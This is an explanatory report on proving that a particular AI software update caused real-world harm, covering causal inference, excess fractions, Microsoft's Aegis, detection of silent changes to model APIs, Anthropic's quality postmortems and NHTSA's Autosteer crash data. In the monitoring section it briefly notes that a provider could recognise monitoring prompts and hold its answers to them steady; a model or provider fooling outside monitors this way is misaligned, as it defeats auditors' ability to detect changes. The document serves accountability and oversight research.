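# How Investigators Establish That a Specific AI Change Caused Field Harm

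## What has to be shown before a software change can be blamed for harm?

Companies keep changing AI products after people have started using them. A carmaker sends new driving software to cars already on the road, a medical supplier updates the program that guides a surgical instrument, or a chatbot company replaces the model behind its website. Most of these changes hurt nobody. Occasionally, though, a run of crashes, injuries or dangerous conversations follows soon after one, and regulators, courts, researchers and journalists have to work out whether the change was to blame, usually without access to the company's code or internal logs.

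Medical researchers and courts have spent decades working out how to show that something caused harm, mostly with drugs, chemicals and cigarettes, and AI investigators can take much of what they need from that work. But software changes far more often than a drug does. Also, if someone kept the old version, investigators can sometimes run it again on the same inputs, while doctors can't go back and see how the same patient would have fared without a drug.

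### What counts as a change

A change is any alteration to a deployed AI system that can affect its behaviour. One kind of change is a new model, which has a new set of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The developer can also rewrite the model's standing instructions, alter the software around it, adjust a setting, move it to different hardware or, in a car, fit a different sensor. A release is a dated, identifiable version of the software or model that the developer puts into use, and its rollout is the period and order in which it reaches vehicles, devices or users. The developer may make some changes, such as a new server setting, without a release number or an announcement.

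A product's name does not reliably identify the version that was running. *Aegis*, by Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, describes how versions vary within Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. When the team behind one central Azure component ships an update, six regions receive it first from one branch of the code, and the remaining regions receive it later from a second branch. The team may also send fixes to selected regions only. Two customers using the same service at the same time can therefore be on different builds. The same is true of cars or chatbots during any staged rollout, so a claim that "the system" did something in March means little until someone has established which version was running, and for whom.

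### The chain of proof

Field harm is injury, loss or dangerous conduct in real use, as opposed to a failure in a test. Before blaming a software change for it, investigators must show that a change with a known date reached the vehicle, device or account before the harm, that the system behaved differently after the change, and that the new behaviour is of a kind that produces this harm. They also need reason to think that the harm would not have happened under the previous version.

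Suppose an update makes a driver-assistance system brake later for cyclists, and a car with that system collides with a cyclist three days after the update's release. The update may not have caused the collision. The car might not have installed it yet. Or it might have installed the update, but recordings show that it braked exactly as before, because the new setting applies only on motorways. The car may have been standing still when the cyclist rode into it, so late braking played no part. Or the cyclist may have swerved out so suddenly that no version of the software would have stopped the car in time.

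That last possibility is the hardest to exclude. Courts apply a "but for" test, asking whether the harm would have occurred without the change. The answer depends on a counterfactual, a situation that differs from the real one in some chosen respect and that nobody can observe. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, point out that even framing the question requires choices. Their example is a woman who took 80 mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. One can compare her with herself on no drug, on 40 mg, or on 80 mg for only two years, and the answers may differ. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, makes a similar point about drug trials, where comparing a drug with a placebo and comparing it with an older drug estimate different effects.

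When people aren't careful about what they compare an AI's behavior with, they can confuse three findings: that the AI was in use, that it failed, and that the change made it fail. A crash report that records driver assistance as switched on establishes only the first. Investigators have to compare what the AI did with what it should have done to show that it failed. They also have to compare it with the previous version to show that the change caused the failure, because that version may have had the same flaw since launch. This last finding matters when deciding whether to go back to the old release, which helps only if the old release was better. It may matter much less for compensation, since a cyclist hurt by badly designed braking has a grievance whichever release introduced the design.

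### A third of the cases, but which third?

Proving that a software release caused harm takes two stages, as it does for a drug. General causation is proof that an exposure can cause, or on average does cause, a kind of harm. Specific causation is proof that it caused the harm in one particular case. Dawid and Musio recount that plaintiffs had to prove both in litigation against Pfizer in the United States, which more than three thousand women joined in 2014, saying that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court held that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg and left the question open for 80 mg. It found specific causation unproven in the test cases. In a software dispute, the release takes the place of the dose.

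Suppose that a harm occurs 10 times per million uses of a product before a change and 15 times per million uses after it. The number of uses measures exposure, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred. Depending on the product, investigators might instead count miles, operations, conversations or school days. They need this figure to compare the two periods, because a product with 50% more users will tend to produce 50% more injuries even if its safety hasn't changed. The argument over Tesla's lane-keeping feature, Autosteer, was largely about missing mileage data. Exposure also affects how easily chance could explain the gap. If there were one million uses in each period, the counts are 10 and 15, and chance alone produces a gap of that size quite often. With ten million uses in each period, the counts are 100 and 150, and chance becomes a poor explanation.

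A confounder might still explain the rise. This is something else that changed at about the same time, or that differs between the groups being compared, and that itself affects the harm. In the standard medical example, given by Dawid and Musio, a doctor who prefers one treatment for sicker patients makes that treatment look bad even if it is no worse than the other. A software release can look harmful for similar reasons if the company sends it first to its heaviest users, or if the rollout coincides with the start of the school year.

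Suppose, though, that the investigator has dealt with all this and the change really did raise the rate. Write R0 for the rate before and R1 for the rate after. The share of the later cases that are in excess of what the old version would have produced, the excess fraction, is

(R1 − R0) / R1 = (15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3.

Of every fifteen people harmed after the change, five would have avoided harm under the old version. Nobody can identify those five, because all fifteen used the new version and were harmed, and the two rates give no way to tell them apart.

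### The doubled rate and what is wrong with it

Civil courts still have to decide about one person. A US plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often interpret as a probability above 50 percent. The excess fraction exceeds one half when R1 is more than twice R0. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the scientific handbook for US judges, explains that some courts combine these two facts. These courts hold that when an exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, a jury may find that it caused the disease of a particular plaintiff who resembles the people in the study.

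On that reasoning, none of the fifteen people in the example would win on the rates alone, because each has a one-in-three chance of being an excess case. The developer would pay nothing, although its update injured five more people per million uses. If the rate had risen from 10 to 21 per million uses, the developer could owe damages to all 21 people, including the ten whom the old version would have hurt anyway. Green and colleagues note that commentators have criticised this all-or-nothing result, and that courts had not started awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the update caused the injury.

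A deeper problem is that the excess fraction is not the probability of causation. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguished excess cases, which would not have occurred within the study period without the exposure, from cases that the exposure helped to cause. Textbooks had conflated the two. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. In one scenario, the radiation brings every case forward by five years. Without it, only six of the 24 would have developed leukaemia after the 20 years, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or a quarter, yet the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. In the other, the radiation causes leukaemia in six men and has no effect on the remaining 18. The excess fraction is still a quarter, but here it equals the share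 of cases that the radiation caused. Someone who knows only the number of exposed cases and the number expected without exposure cannot determine which scenario occurred. Höfler calls it a common fallacy to treat the fraction as the probability that the exposure contributed to a given person's disease.

How much this matters for AI depends on the harm. A collision mostly either happens or does not, but a mental-health crisis that a chatbot may have brought forward by some months looks much more like the first leukaemia story.

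The same gap can arise with software, because an update often fixes one fault and introduces another. With the earlier rates of 10 and 15 per million, the new version might leave the ten old injuries in place and add five. Or it might prevent six of the ten and cause eleven that the old version would have avoided, which also makes fifteen. In that case the update caused eleven of the fifteen injuries, and an injured user who blames it is probably right. Dawid and Musio give formulas for the range of possible probabilities. If users before and after the update are comparable, and the injured person resembles them, the probability of causation is at least 1 − R0/R1, which is the excess fraction. For a harm this rare the upper limit is 1, so rates of 10 and 15 per million are compatible with any probability of causation from one third to 1.

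I think two consequences are easy to miss.

Even if the rate of harm less than doubled after a software change, the change may still be the probable cause of a particular case. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, explains for judges that when the ratio of the two rates is below two, group data alone cannot settle the question and other evidence is needed. Proof that a release made a product safer on average also does not show that it hurt nobody. If the rate fell from 10 to 8, the release may still have caused some of the eight.

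However, several epidemiologists whom Green and colleagues cite distrust ratios below two from observational data, because an unnoticed bias or confounder can easily produce a rise of that size. They are questioning general causation, that is, whether there was any effect at all.

### Getting from the group to one case

Population research does not establish what caused harm in an individual case. The current edition of the judges' handbook, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), describes epidemiology as the study of whether exposing a population to a substance is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. In *Differential Etiology*, Sanders, Faigman and colleagues say that experts have no body of science to turn to for the individual question, though they allow that accident investigation is a partial exception because it studies single events.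 Courts use a method that lawyers invented, in which an expert first "rules in" the suspected cause by showing that it can produce the harm, then "rules out" the competing causes. In the paper's example, loosely based on the Lipitor litigation, the competing causes included the plaintiff's age, high body-mass index, high blood pressure and having a diabetic parent.

Ruling out other causes can greatly raise the chance that the change caused an injury. Green and colleagues describe a disease in which genetics accounts for half of the background cases. For a patient without the genetic cause, a ratio just above 1.5 may be enough. The invented AI product has a ratio of exactly 1.5, with ten background injuries and five excess ones. If a faulty sensor caused half of the background injuries, and the sensor in this case was sound, five background injuries remain to compare with the five excess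 ones. The chance that the change caused this injury then rises from one in three to one in two.

Knowing the circumstances helps in a similar way, because an average can hide very uneven effects. In an illustration that Green and colleagues quote, a ratio of 1.5 may consist of a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. If that tenth represents driving at night, the excess fraction is 80 percent for a night-time crash and about 9 percent for a daytime one, so an investigator who knows the hour of the crash can learn more than from the overall ratio alone.

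The best evidence is a harm that the old version could not have produced. Medicine has a few such signature diseases, such as asbestosis, which does not occur without asbestos. The software equivalent would be a wrong manoeuvre that only the new release can make, and investigators would not need to show that the rate of harm had doubled. Green and colleagues note that courts often don't require population studies when the mechanism is well understood or the injury occurs soon after its cause, as it does in most crashes.

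### What a company can see

A developer with good records can investigate the problem far more directly. Yan and colleagues describe Aegis, a system Microsoft built to identify which software change had damaged its cloud service. The harms are failed or slow requests rather than injuries, but the inference is the same.

Aegis uses records of faults and of changes to code or configuration, including each change's time, place, component and version. For every change, it scores how far faults in the same place rise above their level before the change, giving less weight to later faults. It then compares each fault with faults of the same kind everywhere else, including places that have not received the change. This comparison removes many coincidences, which are common because in a system of this size "there is almost always some change right before a fault spike". Aegis also weights the scores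 by engineers' knowledge of which components can affect which functions. Finally, it combines the scores for each build across all the places running it. A defective build produces a cluster of high scores, though not necessarily everywhere, since some bugs appear only under certain settings.

In January 2022 a build went out with a file missing. Aegis, a system that assesses software deployments, traced a jump in failures in one test region to that build and found that the failure rate for one operation had risen 148-fold. It also projected a 158- to 169-fold rise in regions that had not yet received the build, and the team withdrew it. Few field investigations will have so clear a signal. Over eight months Aegis assessed more than 8,000 deployments, with precision and recall of around 80 percent. Although it had nearly everything an investigator could ask for, it was wrong about roughly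 one in five of the deployments it blamed and missed about one in five of the bad ones.

In April 2022, Aegis wrongly identified an update to a component called AzSM as the cause of a rise in failures. The AzSM team investigated and found the bug in a different component. Aegis did not cover that component's deployments, so it had no record of the change responsible and flagged a nearby one instead.

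Outsiders usually lack much of the evidence needed to blame a software change for harm. They seldom have complete incident counts, only the cases that reached a complaint form, a newspaper or a court. The developer holds the figures on how much the software was used, so outsiders can't turn even a good count into a rate. The old version has often been overwritten on the device or withdrawn from the server, so they can't run the same inputs through it and see whether the outcome differs. They also usually lack the version history, although the date of one Waymo robotaxi release, in August 2025, is public. Without the release date, an investigator doesn't know which incidents happened before the change and which happened after, or whether the injured person had received the change at all.

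## How do outsiders find out what changed, and when?

An investigator without the company's version history has to start with what the company has published. For a car, that may be a recall filing, which can tie a fault to one release, as Waymo's did for its robotaxis. But companies file recalls only for faults that they or a regulator have already recognised, so there may be no filing for a new run of crashes. Release notes cover more changes, but the company decides what goes into them and can't list faults it doesn't know about. Version numbers help when the software runs on the user's device. They help less with a chatbot, because the company can change the model and its instructions on its servers without changing the app's version number.

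Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, also publish system prompts, the instructions that their chatbots receive before a conversation starts. These show what the company meant to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, ran on a modified prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A copy of the approved prompt would not have revealed any of the three. Companies sometimes explain a failure afterwards, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. Such accounts can be very detailed, but they come late and cover only failures that the company is willing to discuss.

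### Names that stay the same

Many businesses build products on another company's model. Their software selects the model by name and exchanges prompts and answers with it through an API (application programming interface). *Silent Updates* (2026) surveys what nine providers disclose to these customers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names. Five document names that customers can pin, meaning the name should keep referring to the same snapshot of the model. Only two publish a central list showing which snapshot a general name such as gpt-5 currently refers to. DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times.

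*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider replacing the model behind a name and a provider keeping the model but changing how it is delivered. After either change, an earlier audit no longer describes the model in use, and nothing in the audit shows that it is out of date. An investigator who tests a chatbot in June to learn how it behaved in March has the same problem, because the chatbot may have changed in between.

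A pinned name may not guarantee that the model is unchanged either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a pinned version of GPT-4o, dated August 2024. The effect it measured averaged 1.18 on the paper's scale in May 2026, but the same protocol gave exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation", which seems too strong to me, since a fault in the experimenters' own software could also produce eight exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues had monitored the same pinned name from June to December 2025 and detected no change, though that doesn't rule out one in 2026.

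### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can also look for changes by sending a fixed set of prompts at different times and comparing the answers. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary even when the model hasn't changed. Outsiders therefore need to check whether the new answers to a prompt differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ from each other.

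Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test for this. They took 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one. For each fragment they collected about ten answers from a reference copy of the model and ten from the service under test, so 250 on each side, and cut every answer off at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then compared answers to the same fragment in pairs, counting the positions at which both had the same token. From these counts they calculated a distance:

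D = average match within the reference answers + average match within the new answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two new answers also share 12, but a reference answer and a new one share only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal, so D would be close to zero.

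Chance alone will push D a little away from zero, so the tester needs to know how large D can get by chance. The tester can find out by mixing all 500 answers together, dealing them at random into two new piles and recalculating D, many times over. If fewer than 5 percent of these shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sets came from different distributions.

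Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision, which providers do to save money. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across alterations was 77.4 percent. It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It could also detect that a model had been given extra training on computer code by looking only at how the model continued Wikipedia text, which is useful to an investigator who doesn't know what kind of behaviour has changed.

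They then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint is one provider's connection to one model. Anyone can download the Llama models, so the researchers had a trustworthy copy to compare against. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from that copy's. Every Perplexity endpoint failed and every Together AI endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

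A failed test does not show that the service got worse. On a set of coding problems, D was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to resellers who claim to provide access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested and does not certify the service.

When a model's weights are secret, outsiders have to compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This is the main practical obstacle for an investigation that begins after somebody is hurt, because nobody can go back and collect the earlier answers, so somebody must already have been recording them.

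### Watching all the time

Continuous monitoring used to be too expensive for most outsiders. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that, at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring of one endpoint costs $146 a year with Gao's test and 14 cents a year with their own method. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which are the scores the model gives to the most likely next tokens. The scores vary from one request to the next, so the researchers compare averages over many requests.

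Researchers queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with downloadable weights, where users might have expected the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details. So most of these changes have a known date but no explanation. At least one was probably trivial, because the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

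*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The researchers instead searched for prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability. Even with randomness set to the minimum, repeating such a prompt produces both answers. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirection on 29 January from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. This is a useful check on the method, although replacing the whole model is about the easiest kind of change to detect.

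An investigator can use these tests to date a change, then compare that date with the dates of the injuries. The tests cannot show what the company altered or whether the alteration made anything more dangerous. A company could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep its answers to them constant, though it would risk embarrassment if anyone found out.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

The results of the best-known attempt to measure how a chatbot changed are easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent on the same task. The June version of GPT-4 also produced far less code that ran without edits.

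Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured changed behaviour rather than lost ability. In the coding test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as written even if the code itself was correct. The first version of the study also used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "not prime" would score zero.

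Chen and colleagues' revised paper tests equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and its figures largely support the critics' argument about ability. The prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version did, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged four characters, and it judged 98.7 percent of the numbers not prime. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0, so most of the fall in accuracy came from GPT-4 no longer writing out its steps.

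For someone investigating harm, though, behaviour usually matters most. A business whose software ran GPT-4's code unedited would have had failures in June, regardless of the model's underlying ability.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI had dated and offered separately, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. Their coding result, a fall from 52 to 10 percent, shows that a new version can behave very differently from the old one, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed a version in secret. Later writers have also cited the study as if it had tested for changes within a version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, says the fall happened "without any version change".

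### When the model is not at fault

Faults in the systems that run a model can make its answers worse, though users who notice the decline tend to suspect that the model itself is worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces weeks of complaints about its Claude models to three such faults.

On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a minority of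 users repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It reversed the change on 2 September. Anthropic also deployed new code for choosing each token, which exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Its postmortem gives the date of that deployment as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault had affected its Haiku 3.5 model, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

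Even Anthropic's engineers struggled to separate the three faults. Symptoms differed between platforms, the company's standard evaluations missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and Anthropic did not at first connect them with the traffic change it had made that day.

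An outside test would probably have missed the routing error in its early weeks. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, only about two of the 250 requests in one run of Gao's test would have been misrouted.

The first public notices also gave little idea of the scale. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) records that on 9 September the company told users the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The company published the figures of 16 and 30 percent about a week later, in its postmortem. The postmortem gives percentages, not numbers of requests. It also gives users no way to check whether a particular conversation went to the wrong server, which someone harmed by a bad answer in August 2025 would need to know.

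A second round of complaints, in spring 2026, had causes even further from the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April, in version 2.1.101.
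- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop.

Only the change of default came with an explanation inside the product. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD complained publicly on GitHub that Claude was too unreliable for difficult engineering work, according to the blog of Gaugr, a software product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the wider complaints in Fortune on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its findings. The users were right that something had got worse, but their complaints could not establish which change was responsible. Anthropic says the people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find the faults.

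Anthropic's API was unaffected throughout, so a monitor sending prompts to it would have detected nothing. An outsider would have had to run Claude Code itself on fixed tasks, and leave a session idle for an hour, to catch the 26 March bug.

Outsiders would have struggled to isolate the effect of the prompt instruction changed on 16 April, because Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, on the same day. Comparing the weeks before and after would have mixed the effects of the instruction and the model. Anthropic could separate them by removing lines from the prompt and rerunning its evaluations on both the new model and the previous one.

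### An experiment whose control group changed

Unrecorded changes can also undermine research that people later rely on as evidence about a product. In autumn 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues, in partnership with Meta, randomly assigned some Facebook users to a reverse chronological news feed, while a control group kept Facebook's usual algorithm. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed.

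Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 emergency changes Meta made around the election, many of them meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues' experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the control group's feed changed partway through. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the original result.

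The two percentages measure different things, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while the experiment counted posts from users with repeated misinformation reports. Their study is also a before-and-after comparison around an election, and they acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation might have enlarged the drop.

*We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and said they had warned against simple readings of them. They had noted in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. I think both sides have a point. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the experiment shows how a chronological feed differed from the algorithm Facebook ran that autumn. It can't show how the feed would have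 compared with Facebook's usual algorithm, though many readers thought it did.

The argument has since widened into one about Meta's influence over the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, who worked on the Meta studies, reject the claim that the researchers let the company control how they coded their variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that findings become harder to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories. They also discuss Meta's emergency measures.

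Better dates could resolve part of the dispute. Jackson, who helped a House committee investigate social media's role in the attack on the US Capitol, says that Meta gave the committee a full list of the measures and the dates each was in force. Only twelve descriptions are public, through a leaked memo. They show that Meta withdrew some measures on 30 November and in early December, while the experiment was still running. With the full list, researchers could divide the experiment's data at each date and see whether the gap between the two feeds grew when the measures began and shrank when they ended.

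## Did harm become more frequent after the change?

Once investigators know when a change took effect, they can compare how often harm occurred before and after it. The best-known such comparison concerns Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla released Autosteer in October 2015, partly as a download for cars already on the road. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, reported that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40 percent after they received Autosteer.

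The claim appears in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed an investigation into a fatal crash in Florida, where a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. NHTSA calculated how many crashes with airbag deployment occurred per mile driven among 43,781 cars, before and after each car received Autosteer. It included all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on. It published the rates, but not the numbers of crashes or miles.

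### The regulator's sum

NHTSA's rate was airbag deployments per million miles. The numbers behind it became public through a lawsuit by a small data-analysis company, which published them in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA's spreadsheet had 86 deployments over 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 over 235.9 million miles after it. With R0 for the earlier rate and R1 for the later one:

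R0 = 86 / 64.8 = 1.33 per million miles

R1 = 192 / 235.9 = 0.81 per million miles

R1 / R0 = 0.61, a fall of 39 percent

Some of that fall could be luck. A confidence interval gives a range of ratios that are reasonably compatible with the counts. For two rates, a common approximation to the 95 percent interval is

(R1 / R0) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

where a and b are the numbers of events in the two periods. With 86 and 192 deployments, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.79, which means a fall of between 21 and 52 percent. If the interval included 1, the data would be compatible with no change at all.

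The interval narrows as the number of events grows. For the invented product whose injuries rose from 10 to 15, it runs from 0.67 to 3.3. If injuries had instead risen from 100 to 150, it would run from 1.16 to 1.93.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for NHTSA's result. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of crashes, not for errors in counting the crashes or the miles.

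### Miles that belonged to neither period

NHTSA asked Tesla what each car's mileage was when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. The mileage at installation is known exactly only when the two readings are equal. Otherwise, the file doesn't show how much of the distance between them the car drove before it had Autosteer. For many cars, one or both readings are missing.

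Quality Control Systems Corp. sorted the cars by which readings they had and worked out how NHTSA had treated each group:

| Odometer readings around the installation | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal readings | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| No readings | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
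| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Only the 5,714 cars with two equal readings have complete mileage for both periods. Their rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles, an increase of 59 percent. The formula above gives an interval of 1.04 to 2.43 for the ratio of the two rates, which barely excludes 1, or no change.

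NHTSA apparently assumed that the 14,791 cars with no readings had Autosteer when Tesla sold them, so it counted all their miles as "after". But the spreadsheet lists three airbag deployments in these cars before Autosteer, which can't be right if they had it from the start.

The same problem is larger among the 14,260 cars with only the later reading. If a car's first reading after the installation was 9,000 miles, it might have covered nearly all of that distance without Autosteer, or almost none of it. NHTSA left such miles out of both periods but counted 15 deployments in these cars as "before". Including the other three, 18 of the 86 earlier deployments have no corresponding miles. Removing those 18 reduces the apparent fall from 39 percent to 22 percent.

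For the 8,881 cars with a gap between their odometer readings, NHTSA left out the miles in the gap. If such a car had 1,000 miles at one reading and 7,000 at the next, NHTSA counted the first 1,000 as "before" and everything beyond 7,000 as "after". It dropped the 6,000 in between, but still assigned every deployment to one period or the other. The gaps add up to about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the mileage NHTSA counted before Autosteer in these cars. Leaving them out inflates both rates, but the earlier one much more, because it is based on so few miles.

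The negative mileage in the table comes from eleven cars whose final odometer reading was missing. NHTSA treated the missing reading as zero and subtracted the earlier reading from it. The error hardly affects the total, but it suggests that nobody had checked the file carefully.

### What if the missing miles are shared out?

One way to see how much the missing miles matter is to recalculate the rates under different assumptions about them. As an illustration, drop the 18 deployments that have no miles, and give half of the 59 million unassigned miles to each period:

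Before: 68 / (64.8 + 29.5) = 0.72 per million miles

After: 192 / (235.9 + 29.5) = 0.72 per million miles

The fall disappears. The interval around the ratio runs from about 0.76 to 1.32, so these numbers are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 32 percent rise.

The exact match is a coincidence, and splitting the unassigned miles equally is only a guess. The rate rose by 48 percent if all of those miles came before Autosteer, but fell by 38 percent, close to NHTSA's original figure, if they all came after it.

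The illustration also partly compares different cars, because its later period includes almost 30,000 cars that contribute nothing to the earlier one. Using only the two groups with miles in both periods, and again splitting the gap equally, gives 0.72 before and 0.75 after. That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the result still depends on the equal split. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were concentrated in cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, so they did not arise at random.

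NHTSA could have avoided much of the guesswork by asking for dates. If a car had 1,000 miles on 1 September and 7,000 on 1 March, and received Autosteer on 1 December, it had probably driven about half of the 6,000 miles by then. MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this kind of estimate on cars from nine manufacturers, excluding Tesla. The researchers hid known odometer readings and estimated them from the readings on either side. Errors were generally below 500 miles, even when the readings were two years apart. Estimates from earlier readings alone were much worse and tended to be too high. MITRE concludes that monthly or even yearly mileage totals are enough for some safety studies, which would spare companies from sharing records of individual trips.

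### Did Autosteer make the cars more dangerous?

Quality Control Systems Corp. did not claim that the 59 percent rise among the cars with complete mileage settled the question. The company said it could not judge whether even these data were trustworthy.

Survivorship bias may explain some of the apparent rise. NHTSA studied cars that eventually received Autopilot, so its data leave out cars wrecked before Autosteer existed but include cars wrecked after receiving it. Leaving out some of the worst early crashes makes the earlier rate too low. Of the 86 cars with an earlier airbag deployment, 83 logged miles after Autosteer arrived, as one would expect if the write-offs had dropped out.

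The company also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the odds of an event. After allowing for mileage, the odds of an airbag deployment were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer, with an interval from 1.57 to 3.8. But in the same model, driving more miles was associated with lower odds of a deployment, when it should raise them. The company suggests that the mileage data may be inaccurate, or that a crash takes a car off the road and so lowers its mileage. Either explanation would also make the 2.4 figure unreliable, so the plain 59 percent rise is safer to quote.

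Other safety features changed during the comparison. *Reality check* (2018), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reports that Tesla activated forward collision warnings in January 2015, automatic braking and blind-spot warnings in March, and Autosteer in October. Some of the miles before Autosteer were therefore driven without any of the other features, while the later miles were driven with them. If those features prevent crashes, they would make Autosteer look better than it was.

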